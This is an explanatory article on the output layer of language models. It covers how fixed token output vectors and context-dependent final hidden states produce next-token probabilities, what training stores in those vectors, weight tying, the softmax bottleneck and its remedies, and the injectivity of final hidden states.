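# Whether the output-layer token embeddings of language models carry context and combine into multi-token concepts

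## How a language model scores its next token

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text, or token, that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write their answers by repeatedly choosing a token, adding it to the text and computing the probabilities again. To compute them, the network compares a vector (an ordered list of numbers) calculated from the text so far with a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary. A better match gives a token a higher probability. Researchers studying what a model has computed internally often use the same fixed vectors to translate its internal states into words. How well this works depends on what information the vectors contain, and it is harder for a concept like "black hole", whose name takes two tokens and so has no vector of its own.

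### From text to hidden states

A tokenizer, which developers fix before they train the network, cuts text into units called tokens, drawn from a finite vocabulary. A common word usually takes one token and a rarer word several. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), which matched brain recordings to the internal states of Meta's model Llama 3.1, gives the example of "corkscrew", which the Llama tokenizer splits into "c" (with the space before it), "orks" and "crew". Vocabularies have grown, in Llama's case from 32,000 entries for Llama 2 to 202,048 for Llama 4 (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026, *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*), but a two-word phrase still generally takes at least two tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) points out that "black hole" and "black coffee" share the token "black".

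The model first looks up each token in a table of input vectors, so the vector it starts with depends only on the token. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every position, with a mask that limits each update to information from that position and earlier ones. The vector at a given layer and position is called the hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states has 4,096 numbers.

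*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the hidden state at the first layer as encoding "little more than the identity of the current token". By the last layer, the network can compute a prediction directly from the hidden state. The brain-recording study used this difference between layers. At layer 0, the target for "corkscrew" was the vector for "crew", so information about the earlier story did not help a decoder. At layer 20, the target depended on the preceding text, so that information could help.

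A language model computes a final hidden state at every position and can use each one to predict the next token. Thomas (2025), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 15*, gives the example "the fat cat sat on the". From the state at the first "the", the model scores what might follow that word alone, which could be almost any noun or adjective, while from the state at the last "the" it scores what might follow the whole phrase. Training uses all of these predictions at once, but the model needs only the last one to extend a text.

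### From the hidden state to a probability

The final weight matrix, called the unembedding matrix, has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each row is as long as the hidden state. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B has 248,320 rows of 2,560 numbers, which is about 636 million weights, or about 16% of the model's nominal size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 201,088 rows of 2,880. The row for a token y is its output vector, written u_y. At the input, the network fetches only the rows for its input tokens, but at the output, as Kadav and colleagues note, it multiplies the hidden state by the entire matrix at every step.

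The model normalises the state before that multiplication. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) describes the two common forms of normalisation. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides the state by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The Pythia models, which researchers often study because their training is public, use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean. In an RMSNorm model, the divisor varies with the text but is the same for every candidate token, so it can sharpen or flatten the distribution without changing the order of the candidates.

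The learned weights do not vary with the text, so they can be folded into the unembedding matrix. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that the logits stay the same if each row is multiplied by the weights, coordinate by coordinate, and then has its mean subtracted if the model uses mean subtraction. "The output vector of a token" is therefore slightly ambiguous, because the raw row and the folded row give identical predictions but can differ in length and direction. The choice between them can change the measured distances between rows.

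Write h(x) for the normalised final hidden state after the text x. A token's score, its logit, is the inner product u_y · h(x): multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(y | x) = exp(u_y · h(x)) / Σ_v exp(u_v · h(x))

where v runs over the whole vocabulary. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the rule shortens to p(y | x) ∝ exp(u_y · h(x)), the form in which Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, state it. Some models depart from it a little. Google's Gemma 4 passes its logits through a tanh curve, which limits how large they can get, before the softmax.

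In this formula the text enters only through h(x), and the candidate token only through u_y.

### A worked example

The model in this example has a vocabulary of three tokens and hidden states of two numbers. If the text so far is "At the centre of the galaxy sits a" and the layers turn it into the hidden state (2, 1), the logit of "black" is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. The other two logits are 1.2 and 0.5. Exponentiating the three logits gives 12.18, 3.32 and 1.65, which add up to 17.15. Dividing each by that total gives the probabilities in the fourth column.

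| Token | Output vector | Logit at (2, 1) | Probability | Logit at (−1, 2) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.03 |
| white | (0.5, 0.2) | 1.2 | 0.19 | −0.1 | 0.03 |
| hole | (−0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.10 | 3.5 | 0.95 |

Suppose the model produces "black". The layers run again on the longer text, and the new final hidden state is (−1, 2). The probability of "hole" rises from 0.10 to 0.95 (the last column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding). The new context changed the hidden state but not the output vectors, so the vector for "hole" is still (−0.5, 1.5).

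A model's probability for a whole phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the text before it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives this formula for answers of any length, with a new hidden state after each token. Here "black hole" gets 0.71 × 0.95, or about 0.67. The calculation uses no vector for "black hole". The link between the two words is in the second hidden state, which the layers computed from text that already ended in "black".

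The toy model also shows that different output vectors can produce the same probabilities. Adding (1, 1) to all three output vectors raises every logit by 3 at the hidden state (2, 1), and the softmax cancels the increase. Kadav and colleagues checked this on real models with a plain softmax, and the shifted matrices reproduced the original predictions almost exactly. The shift doesn't change the difference between any two rows, so it doesn't change the log of the odds between two tokens a and b, which is (u_a − u_b) · h(x).

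Park and colleagues describe a larger freedom in choosing the vectors. Applying any invertible linear map to the output vectors and the matching inverse map to the hidden states leaves every probability unchanged. For instance, suppose we double the first coordinate of each output vector and halve the first coordinate of each hidden state. "Black" becomes (2, 0.5), the state (2, 1) becomes (1, 1), and the logit is still 2.5. But the inner product between "black" and "hole" goes from 0.25 to −1.25, so the two vectors are mildly similar in one copy of the model and opposed in the other, though the copies behave identically. Such a change could occur in a real model, since the learned weights in the final normalisation could do the halving. Training settles on one copy through its random starting point and the details of the optimiser, so similarities measured in a real model need not be accidental.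 But treating them as meaningful requires evidence beyond the model's good predictions.

The distance between two hidden states can also be a misleading guide to how much their predictions differ. In Xu's example, "cup" and "glass" may both be likely after "She poured the milk into the", and a tiny shift in the difference between their logits can decide which one ranks higher. Raising both logits equally doesn't affect that ranking. Xu changed the final hidden state along the 5% of directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least, and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length. In all ten models, from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, the logits moved less than under the random changes, but the predicted distribution changed several times as much on average. These directions carry a large share of the difference between the leading candidates. A minority of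 texts accounts for much of this average, though. Depending on the model, the overall change in prediction was larger than the random one in only 47 to 68% of documents.

### Tied and untied vectors

A language model has one table of vectors for representing input tokens and another for scoring possible output tokens. Both tables have one row per token, and in most designs the rows are the same length, so a developer can use a single table for both purposes. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016) recommended this practice, called weight tying. The input and output vectors for "black" are identical in a tied model, but in an untied model they are separate parameters that can become different during training.

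Tying saves memory, above all in small models. In the untied Pythia family, the input and output tables make up 73.4% of the parameters of the 70-million-parameter model but 9.2% at 2.8 billion, according to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026). Tying would remove one table, shrinking the smaller model from 70.4 to 44.7 million parameters but the larger one by less than 5%. Developers have mostly tied the vectors in smaller models and left them untied in larger ones. GPT-2 tied its vectors, as do the more recent small and medium models Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2, according to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026). DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 do not. Alibaba's Qwen3 family ties them in models of up to 4 billion parameters but not in those of 8 billion or more.

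Tying affects prediction quality as well as memory. Press and Wolf found that it improved the predictions of the recurrent networks of their day, and a similar effect still appears at small scale. In *on\'ona* (2026), the loss of a 142-million-parameter model was slightly higher, by 0.009 nats, with an untied output table than with a tied one (a nat is the unit of log-probability in natural logarithms). Tying also affects what the shared vectors store, because their use in the output layer dominates their early training. With or without tying, the matrix maps the final hidden vector to one raw score per token, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains in a footnote.

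A small experiment by Thomas shows that, without its layers, a tied model usually gives the highest score to the token it was given. He took the input vectors of "to be or not to be" from BERT, an older Google model, together with the markers that open and close the sequence, and multiplied them by the same table, skipping every layer in between. The token already there scored highest at seven of the eight positions, and the closing marker came second at its own. The toy model behaves similarly if its vectors are tied. Feeding the vector for "black", (1, 0.5), directly into the scoring step gives logits of 1.25 for "black", 0.6 for "white" and 0.25 for "hole". To predict "hole", the layers must use the preceding text to move the state from (1, 0.5) to somewhere like (−1, 2).

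### Two things called an output embedding

"Embedding" is a loose word for any vector that represents a piece of language, so "output-layer embedding" can refer to either a row of the final weight matrix, which is the same in every text, or the final hidden state, which the network computes anew for each text. Press and Wolf used "output embedding" for the weight matrix, and *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) follows them. Park and colleagues use "embedding" for the vector computed from the context and call a word's fixed vector its "unembedding". *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls the final hidden state the "final-layer embedding".

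Much of the disagreement about whether output-layer embeddings carry context comes from confusing output vectors with final hidden states. The final hidden state depends on context, as in the example, where adding one word changed it from (2, 1) to (−1, 2), while the output vectors are the same in every context. Two people can therefore give opposite answers and both be right, because they mean different vectors. From here on, "output vector" means the fixed row and "final hidden state" means the vector that changes with the text.

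An output vector might also carry context in a subtler sense. Training adjusted the row for "hole" over a very large number of passages, many about astronomy and many about golf or drilling, and its numbers may well retain some trace of those contexts. What does a single fixed vector store about the contexts in which its token occurred, and what can it not express? Can the vectors for "black" and "hole" be combined into one that stands for a black hole, given that the model never needs such a vector to write the phrase? And if a researcher compares a hidden state from the middle of a model with the output vectors and finds that "black" ranks near the top, what does that prove about the information the model has encoded?

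## What one fixed vector per token stores and cannot express

A token's output vector starts as random numbers, and training updates determine what it stores. A few lines of calculus give these updates exactly for the output layer. They show how the vector picks up traces of context even though it is the same in every context, and why nobody can recover a single context from it.

### How training changes an output vector

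Training lowers a loss, which at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the text x continues with the token w, the loss is

−log p(w | x) = −u_w · h(x) + log Σ_v exp(u_v · h(x))

Take any token y in the vocabulary. Its vector u_y occurs in the first term only if y is the token that came next, and the derivative there is −h(x). It always occurs in the sum, and the derivative of the logarithm with respect to u_y is p(y | x) h(x). Adding the two and summing over all training positions gives the gradient:

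∂L/∂u_y = Σ_x (p(y | x) − 1[y came next]) h(x)

The term 1[y came next] is 1 where y came next and 0 elsewhere. Training moves u_y a small step against this gradient. Where y came next, the step adds the hidden state scaled by 1 − p(y | x), so a surprising occurrence changes u_y more than an expected one. Where another token came next, the step subtracts the hidden state scaled by p(y | x).

In the toy model, the state (2, 1) gave "black", "white" and "hole" the probabilities 0.71, 0.19 and 0.10, and "black" came next. With a step size of 0.1, the vector for "black" moves by 0.1 × 0.29 × (2, 1), or about (0.058, 0.029). "White" moves by (−0.038, −0.019) and "hole" by (−0.020, −0.010). At the next position the state is (−1, 2) and "hole" comes next, so the vector for "hole" moves towards (−1, 2), but only by (−0.005, 0.010), because the model already gave it a probability of 0.95. Since that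 state depends on the "black" before it, the vector for "hole" is partly shaped by a word that often precedes it.

Yao and Xu (2025), in *Probability Signature*, derive the same rule in a form that is easier to interpret. The positive part of the update to a token's vector is the token's frequency times the average hidden state that preceded it. The update then subtracts an average of the hidden states over all texts, each weighted by the probability the model gave the token there. In their simplest model, which has no layers, the hidden state is the sum of the input vectors in the text. The positive part is therefore a sum of other tokens' input vectors, weighted by how often each appears in texts that the token follows. "Hole" would move towards the input vectors of "black", "golf" and "drill". Yao and Xu also trained models with the Qwen2.5 architecture on ordinary text, and found that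 statistics of this kind matched the structure of the vectors, especially for pairs of very similar tokens.

A transformer's hidden states are richer than a sum of input vectors, but they enter the update in the same way. Every occurrence of "hole", in astronomy or on a golf course, adds to the same few thousand numbers, and a sum keeps no record of its parts. The finished vector isn't an average of its token's contexts either. The updates cancel out when

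Σ_{x: y came next} h(x) = Σ_x p(y | x) h(x)

that is, when the hidden states that preceded y add up to the same total as all the hidden states weighted by the probability of y. Training looks for vectors that bring the predictions into this balance. The vector for "hole" therefore reflects what sets its contexts apart from those in which the model would otherwise expect it. (The formula is exact for plain gradient descent. Practical optimisers rescale the coordinates separately, and the hidden states change as the layers learn, so the sum includes states that the finished model no longer produces.)

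### Which tokens follow which texts

Because "black" and "white" follow many of the same texts, they receive similar updates and end up with similar vectors. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, work out what vectors these updates lead to. They build a table with a row for each token and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the token ever follows that context in the training data and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's mean from its entries. With a vocabulary of 1,000, a context that has ten possible continuations gets a column with 0.99 for those ten tokens and −0.01 for the others.

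Singular value decomposition breaks such a table into factors and orders them by how much of the table each accounts for. Every factor gives each token a positive or negative coordinate. Under the paper's assumptions, the directions of the model's output vectors approach those defined by these coordinates, with larger factors weighted more heavily, even though the model never builds the table. For a small dataset of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is the tulip", the largest factor separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals.

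Larger factors also appear earlier in training. In the theory, a factor with singular value σ appears after a time proportional to 1/σ. A two-layer transformer trained on the same sentences distinguished animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data, but learned finer groups, such as organisms that live in water, between the 40th and the 200th.

On ordinary text, the individual factors had no clear meaning, but Zhao and Thrampoulidis combined the signs of the top five to seven and got recognisable groups of past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. They used datasets reduced to 1,000 tokens and 10,000 contexts. The table for GPT-2 would have taken too much computation, so they factored the output matrix itself and again found meaningful groups. This shows that the groups exist in a real model, but it doesn't test whether they come from the table. The theory also assumes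 that training can place each context's hidden state freely and that the vectors have at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has tokens, but in Qwen3.5 4B they have about a hundredth as many. The proof of the learning order uses squared error instead of the usual loss.

### Token frequency

The table records whether a token can follow a context, while the gradient also depends on how often it does. At the start of training, the model gives every token a probability of about 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size. Suppose the hidden states share a component m, as they do when they all point in roughly the same direction. Over N positions, the vector of a token that occurs N_y times then moves along m by a total amount proportional to N_y − N/V. The vectors of tokens more common than average move towards m and those of rarer tokens move away from it, so frequent tokens soon score higher in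 every context.

This fits the findings of *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024). Output vectors captured how often tokens occur in the training text early in training, before the parameters had visibly begun to converge. The paper also found an approximately linear relation between the output vectors and the logarithms of the tokens' output probabilities. Deleting more than 30% of the vectors' dimensions hardly changed the predictions.

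Frequency also affects the vectors' lengths. Lopardo and colleagues plotted length against frequency for OLMo-1B, a model with public training data, after 10,000 training steps. More frequent tokens had longer output vectors, up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, but the most common tokens had shorter ones again. The input vectors of the untied version had hardly changed from their initial lengths.

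Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, looked for the directions that carry this information. They split the hidden-state space of a Qwen, a Llama and a Mistral model into directions, ordered by how strongly the unembedding matrix amplifies each one. They then calculated a hidden state whose logits reflect the overall frequencies of tokens in a large corpus, removed one direction at a time, and measured how far the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens moved. Removing the directions that the matrix amplifies most and least changed these logits the most. The logits of infrequent and randomly chosen tokens depended much less on these directions. This may be connected to Xu's finding that small changes along the least amplified directions had an outsized effect on predictions, since frequent tokens are often among the leading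 candidates for the next token.

The frequency directions can distort any comparison between a hidden state and the output vectors. Wu and colleagues listed the tokens that best matched vectors representing whole passages. For a passage about interpreting the internal states of GPT, the best matches in Llama included "the", "a" and a comma. After the team removed the directions at both ends, the list included "activations", "representations" and some meaningless fragments. On a benchmark of tasks such as text retrieval and classification, removing half of the directions this way raised the average score by 3.0% to 14.1%, depending on the model and the prompt. In a test with the Qwen model, keeping a random half of the coordinates gave worse results than no filtering.

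### What tying does to the shared vector

In a tied model the same vector also represents the token at the input, but its output role probably shapes it more. The output role changes the vector at least slightly at every training position, because the model always gives the token some probability, while the input role changes it only when the token is in the text. Lopardo and colleagues recorded both kinds of gradient during the first 1,000 training steps of a tied OLMo-1B and found that the output side supplied about 70% of the total. In the untied version, the output vectors also changed more than the input vectors. After 20,000 steps, the average cosine similarity with their initial values was 0.56 for the output vectors and 0.87 for the input vectors (a cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

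In an untied model, a token's input and output vectors look almost unrelated. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) found them largely perpendicular in several models, and Lopardo and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.012 in OLMo-1B. This is weaker evidence of a difference in content than it seems, because two tables can store the same relations among tokens in different coordinates. When Lopardo and colleagues first fitted a linear map from one table to the other, the similarity rose to 0.574 for OLMo-1B and 0.518 for Pythia 2.8B. Part of that rise comes from the fitting itself, which would produce a similarity of roughly 0.23 between two tables of random numbers the size of Pythia's. The input and output tables evidently share a good deal of structure, but a linear map falls well short of turning one into the other.

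After the same kind of fitting, the tied OLMo-1B's vectors had a similarity of 0.719 with the untied model's output vectors and 0.525 with its input vectors. A comparison of the tied GPT-Neo 2.7B with the untied Pythia 2.8B gave 0.637 and 0.507. The OLMo developers had trained their two models on different versions of the data, so tying wasn't the only difference. To test the cause directly, Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied model with its input gradients multiplied by five. By step 10,000 its similarity to the untied input vectors had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to the output vectors had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the predicted direction but are small and come from single training runs.

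The first layers of a tied model thus start from vectors that mostly reflect their role at the output, which may be a disadvantage. Lopardo and colleagues trained a separate translator to turn each layer's states into predictions. In the tied OLMo-1B, the predictions translated from the input were 9.2 bits away from the model's final predictions, compared with 7.0 bits in the untied one. The researchers caution that later layers may make up for the difference.

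Tied vectors also tend to be more crowded. Guha measured crowding as the mean cosine similarity between all pairs of a model's input vectors, plus two standard deviations. The result was 0.21 for Qwen3 4B, which is tied, and 0.06 for Qwen3 8B, which isn't. Nearly all the models above 0.2 were tied, although a few tied models, including some Gemma models, were below 0.1. Developers mostly tie the vectors of small models, so size may account for part of the pattern.

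### One vector for several senses

"Hole" means one thing in astronomy and another in golf, but it has a single vector in each table. In *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, Grindrod (2024) treats the input vector as a standing meaning that is adjusted to the surrounding words by attention, the mechanism that passes information between positions. Theorists of language disagree about whether, for a word with several related senses, speakers store a core representation or a continuous range of meanings that vary with context. Grindrod argues that the transformer combines the two.

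An output vector only has to produce a high logit wherever its token comes next. This doesn't require selecting one of the token's senses, and no step at the output does so. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 0) after a text about golf and (0, 3) after a text about astronomy. The output vector (1, 1) then gives "hole" a logit of 3 in both cases. It also gives "hole" a logit of 3 for every state on the line between these two, such as (1.5, 1.5), whatever text produced that state. So if "hole" should come next in both kinds of text, the layers have to keep the states of unrelated texts out of the region between the two states, or give another token a higher logit there.

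An observer also can't tell from the vector (1, 1) that "hole" has more than one sense, because the same vector would equally suit a word with one sense whose contexts all produce states near (1.5, 1.5). A model could store a separate output vector for each sense and add up the probabilities of a token's senses. But that would enlarge a matrix that already takes a lot of memory and computation, and the model would have to learn the senses without labels.

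### Tokens that lie between other tokens

The same geometry restricts which tokens can be likely at the same time. Suppose the toy model's vocabulary also contains "grey", with a vector halfway between those of "black" and "white", at (0.75, 0.35). Since a logit is an inner product, the logit of "grey" is always the average of the logits of "black" and "white". After the words "In this game of chess she is playing", the next token should be "black" or "white" and almost never "grey". But whenever "black" and "white" have equal logits, "grey" has the same logit too. For example, the hidden state (3, −5) gives all three a logit of 0.5 and "hole" a logit of −9, so each colour has a probability of about one third.

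No other state gives a better result, because the probability of "grey" is always √(p(black) × p(white)). If "black" and "white" are equally likely, "grey" is as likely as each of them.

"Grey" can also never rank first by itself, because its score is the average of two other tokens' scores and can't exceed the larger one. The same is true of any token whose vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, with positive weights. This is easy to arrange in two dimensions but unlikely to happen by chance in thousands. It would be impossible if all output vectors had the same length, since no point on a sphere is an average of other points on it. Researchers searched 7 language models and 143 translation models for tokens that can never rank first. They found none in the language models and some in 13 of the translation models, where the tokens were all noisy and infrequent.

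The problem with two distant tokens has turned up in a language model. Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, give the example of a jester who debates whether to bow first to the king or to the woman, and then decides "on the". Ideally, "king" and "woman" would each get a probability of about 0.4. GPT-2 gave 0.5 to "woman", 0.2 to "queen" and 0.1 to "man". The explanation is that the vectors of the four words roughly form a parallelogram, in which king + woman = man + queen. If the parallelogram were exact, then in every context

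p(king) × p(woman) = p(man) × p(queen)

and "king" and "woman" could never both have a probability above one quarter. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) traces the problem to the fact that output vectors are independent of context. "King" and "queen" keep their similar vectors even in a sentence where only one of them makes sense.

In real models, however, the parallelograms are only approximate. When Guha computed king − man + woman from a model's input vectors, "queen" was among the 40 nearest tokens but wasn't the nearest. If "grey" were slightly off the line between "black" and "white", a hidden state could make "black" and "white" likely but "grey" unlikely by pointing strongly in the direction opposite to grey's offset from the line. That would require an extreme hidden state, which normalisation or training may prevent.

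### The softmax bottleneck

Before "grey" was added to the vocabulary, the toy model could produce any set of nonzero probabilities. Three tokens have two independent log-odds, and a hidden state of two numbers can set both. Four tokens have three independent log-odds, so two numbers cannot set all three independently, wherever the fourth vector lies. Qwen3.5 4B has 248,319 independent log-odds and a hidden state of 2,560 numbers.

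The general limit concerns rank, the number of independent patterns needed to build up the rows of a table. If we write the logits of many texts in a table, with a row for each text and a column for each token, every row is a combination of the same d patterns, where d is the length of the hidden state. The softmax subtracts a constant from each row, which adds at most one pattern, so the log-probabilities have rank at most d + 1. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proved the consequence. If the log-probabilities of the real language have a higher rank than that, the model gets the distribution wrong in at least one context, however good its layers are. The paper also put forward the hypothesis that natural language does have a high rank. (A related low-rank structure extends to continuations of several tokens.)

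Later results suggest that the limit is mild for the most likely tokens. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that hidden states of two numbers are enough to rank the right token first and give it the right probability, to any desired precision and for a vocabulary of any size V. If the output vectors are evenly spaced around a circle, a hidden state that points at one of them ranks that token first, and making the state longer raises the token's probability from 1/V towards 1. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) extends this to the top m tokens, with bounds showing that even a random output matrix can produce accurate probabilities for rather large m.

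These theorems don't remove the difficulty in the jester example. A random matrix seldom places one token's vector halfway between two others, but training gives similar vectors to tokens that follow similar texts, and those tokens are also the most likely to be candidates for the same position. Chang and McCallum therefore say the problem arises among words whose vectors lie in a small subspace.

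Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested the hypothesis on natural language. Izzo counted which tokens follow about 84,000 different strings in the Pile, the training corpus of the Pythia models, then used an optimiser to fit hidden states and output vectors to those counts. The vectors had 2,560 numbers each, the size used in Pythia 2.8B, and the hidden states could take any values instead of being computed from the text. The fitted distributions were much closer to the real ones than the predictions of even the largest trained Pythia models. At least for these strings, then, the rank of the output layer isn't what keeps the models from matching their data. Training involves some 300 billion predictions, and Izzo leaves open whether the low-rank fit would still succeed with many more strings.

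A narrow output layer might do more harm during training. The gradient that reaches the final hidden state is

∂L/∂h = Σ_v (p(v | x) − 1[v came next]) u_v

The prediction error has a number for every token in the vocabulary, but the layers receive only the sum of the output vectors weighted by those numbers, which has just as many entries as the hidden state. In models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families, Godey and Artzi found that 95 to 99% of the error's norm is lost in this step. That figure overstates how much useful information is lost, because the missing part describes changes in the logits that no change to the hidden state could produce while the output vectors stay fixed.

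Their training experiments are better evidence. They trained eight models with identical layers, about 2 billion parameters in all, and restricted the rank of the output matrix to values from 32 to 4,096. The model with rank 4,096 needed 700 million tokens of text to reach the loss that the model with rank 32 reached after about 11 billion. A low rank also limits which distributions a model can express, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect on learning. A second experiment isolates it by using an artificial language that a model with hidden states of 576 numbers can represent perfectly. Each text in the language consisted of one repeated symbol. The model learned the language when there were 1,024 symbols, but with 131,072 it failed at every learning rate they tried, even though each symbol came up in training about 300 times.

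### Proposed remedies

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* proposed a mixture of softmaxes. The model computes several hidden states for the same position, turns each into a probability distribution using the same output vectors, and takes a weighted average of the distributions. In the chess example, the state (10, 6) gives "black" a probability of 0.97, and the state (−7, −11) gives "white" 0.97. An equal mixture gives 0.48 to each and only 0.03 to "grey", which no single state could do. The drawback is that with K components, the model has to do the work of the output layer K times, as *The Quantum Shortcut* (2026) notes.

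Later designs tried to get the same benefit with less computation. *The Quantum Shortcut* lists Sigsoftmax, which changes the function that turns logits into probabilities, and Mixtape, which replaces the full mixture with a gating scheme that takes less compute. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (2019) passes every logit through a learned increasing function before the softmax. This can raise the rank, but it doesn't solve the chess player example, because an increasing function keeps equal logits equal and preserves the order of the tokens. "Grey" stays as likely as "black" and "white" and still can't come first.

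Despite these designs, the plain softmax is still the most popular choice, according to Izzo. Godey and Artzi say that mixtures and nonlinear output functions were meant to enlarge the set of possible distributions, but do not solve the training problem. The gradient that reaches a hidden state of d numbers has only d numbers itself, whatever function turns that state into logits.

The newest remedy gives the model a second way of scoring tokens. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, keep the ordinary output layer and add a component that can copy a token from earlier in the text. It computes a vector, called a key, from the hidden state at each earlier position and compares it with a vector computed from the current state. A softmax over the positions turns the matches into probabilities, and a token that occurs at several positions collects the probability of all of them.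 The model then mixes the two predictions:

p(y | x) = (1 − λ) p_fixed(y | x) + λ p_copy(y | x)

where p_fixed comes from the output vectors, p_copy from the keys, and the model sets the weight λ anew at each position. This would suit the jester's sentence well, since "king" and "woman" both occur in it. Such repetition is common. In FineWeb-Edu, a widely used training corpus, about 60% of tokens have already occurred in the preceding 4,000 or so.

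Godey and Artzi trained models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters with and without the copying component. At the largest size, models with the component reached the final loss of those without it 1.25 times as fast when their layers could attend to the whole text, and twice as fast when each layer could attend only to a window of 256 tokens. The component added about 3% to the computation. It raised average scores on standard benchmarks by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points, and scores on LAMBADA, a test in which the missing word has often appeared earlier in the passage, by 2.5 to 4 points. Predictions also improved for tokens that the models didn't copy, which fits Godey and Artzi's view that the main benefit is a second route for the gradient. The component outperformed an earlier copying design from *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks*.

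A key, unlike an output vector, depends on context. If "black" occurs once in a sentence about coffee and once in a sentence about collapsed stars, the two occurrences have different keys, and the model can score one higher than the other. But a token has a key only where it already appears in the text. For every other token, the model relies on that token's fixed vector in the output matrix.

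## How much context the final hidden state carries

A language model computes the final hidden state from the whole preceding text, so the state could carry much of that text. But no other position uses the state after the last layer. The model uses it only to score the next token, and training optimizes it only for that. Other information can still remain in it, because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it.

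Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, shows both pressures at work in single predictions. For a given text, Golden held the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and the gates inside the layers at the values they take for that text. The rest of the computation is then linear, and the final state splits into one term per input token:

h(x) = Σ_i J_i(x) e_i

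Here e_i is the input vector of the i-th token, and J_i(x) is a matrix that depends on the entire text. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the sum matched the true state to about one part in a million. After "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B gives "most" the highest probability. Golden broke each matrix into its main directions, a few of which accounted for nearly all of it, and looked up the tokens that best matched them. The input directions matched tokens such as "bridge", "Marin" and "is", and the output directions repeatedly matched "most" and "one". So every word of the text contributes to the final state, but much of that contribution pushes the state towards words that could come next.

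### Why different prompts give different states

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proved that different prompts almost never end in the same final hidden state, even though some steps in a transformer discard information. For example, RMSNorm turns (2, 1) and (4, 2) into the same vector, and attention averages over positions.

Let r(s) be the final hidden state at the last position of the prompt s. According to the theorem, the map r is injective with probability one, meaning that r(s) ≠ r(s′) for every pair of different prompts s and s′ up to the model's maximum length. The theorem assumes that the starting weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, that training takes a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, and that the layers consist of analytic functions, such as the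 exponential in the softmax. A function is analytic if a power series describes it around every point.

The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve has no area. Finding one setting of the weights that gives the prompts different final states rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, switching off the layers is enough, because the final state is then just the token's input vector plus a vector for its position. If they differ only earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position. Random weights therefore have zero probability of making the two states coincide. There are finitely many prompts, so the same holds for all pairs together.

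The probability of a collision remains zero after any finite number of training steps. Each gradient step is an analytic map which, outside a set of weights with zero volume, can stretch and bend a region of weights but cannot flatten it to zero volume.

The theorem has exceptions. If two tokens have identical input vectors, swapping one for the other changes nothing. Real models also store rounded numbers, and rounding isn't analytic. A state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has at most 2^65,536 possible values. A token from Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits to specify, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than states, and some prompts must share a state. Nearly all of those prompts are random strings, though, so this is little evidence about the texts people write.

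Experiments are more informative for ordinary text. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-position states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model they tested. They counted two states as a collision if they were within 0.000001 of each other, and the closest pair at the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.62 apart. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states. This gave about 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3 1B, again with no collisions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models, even after rounding the states to 8 bits.

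### Recovering the prompt from hidden states

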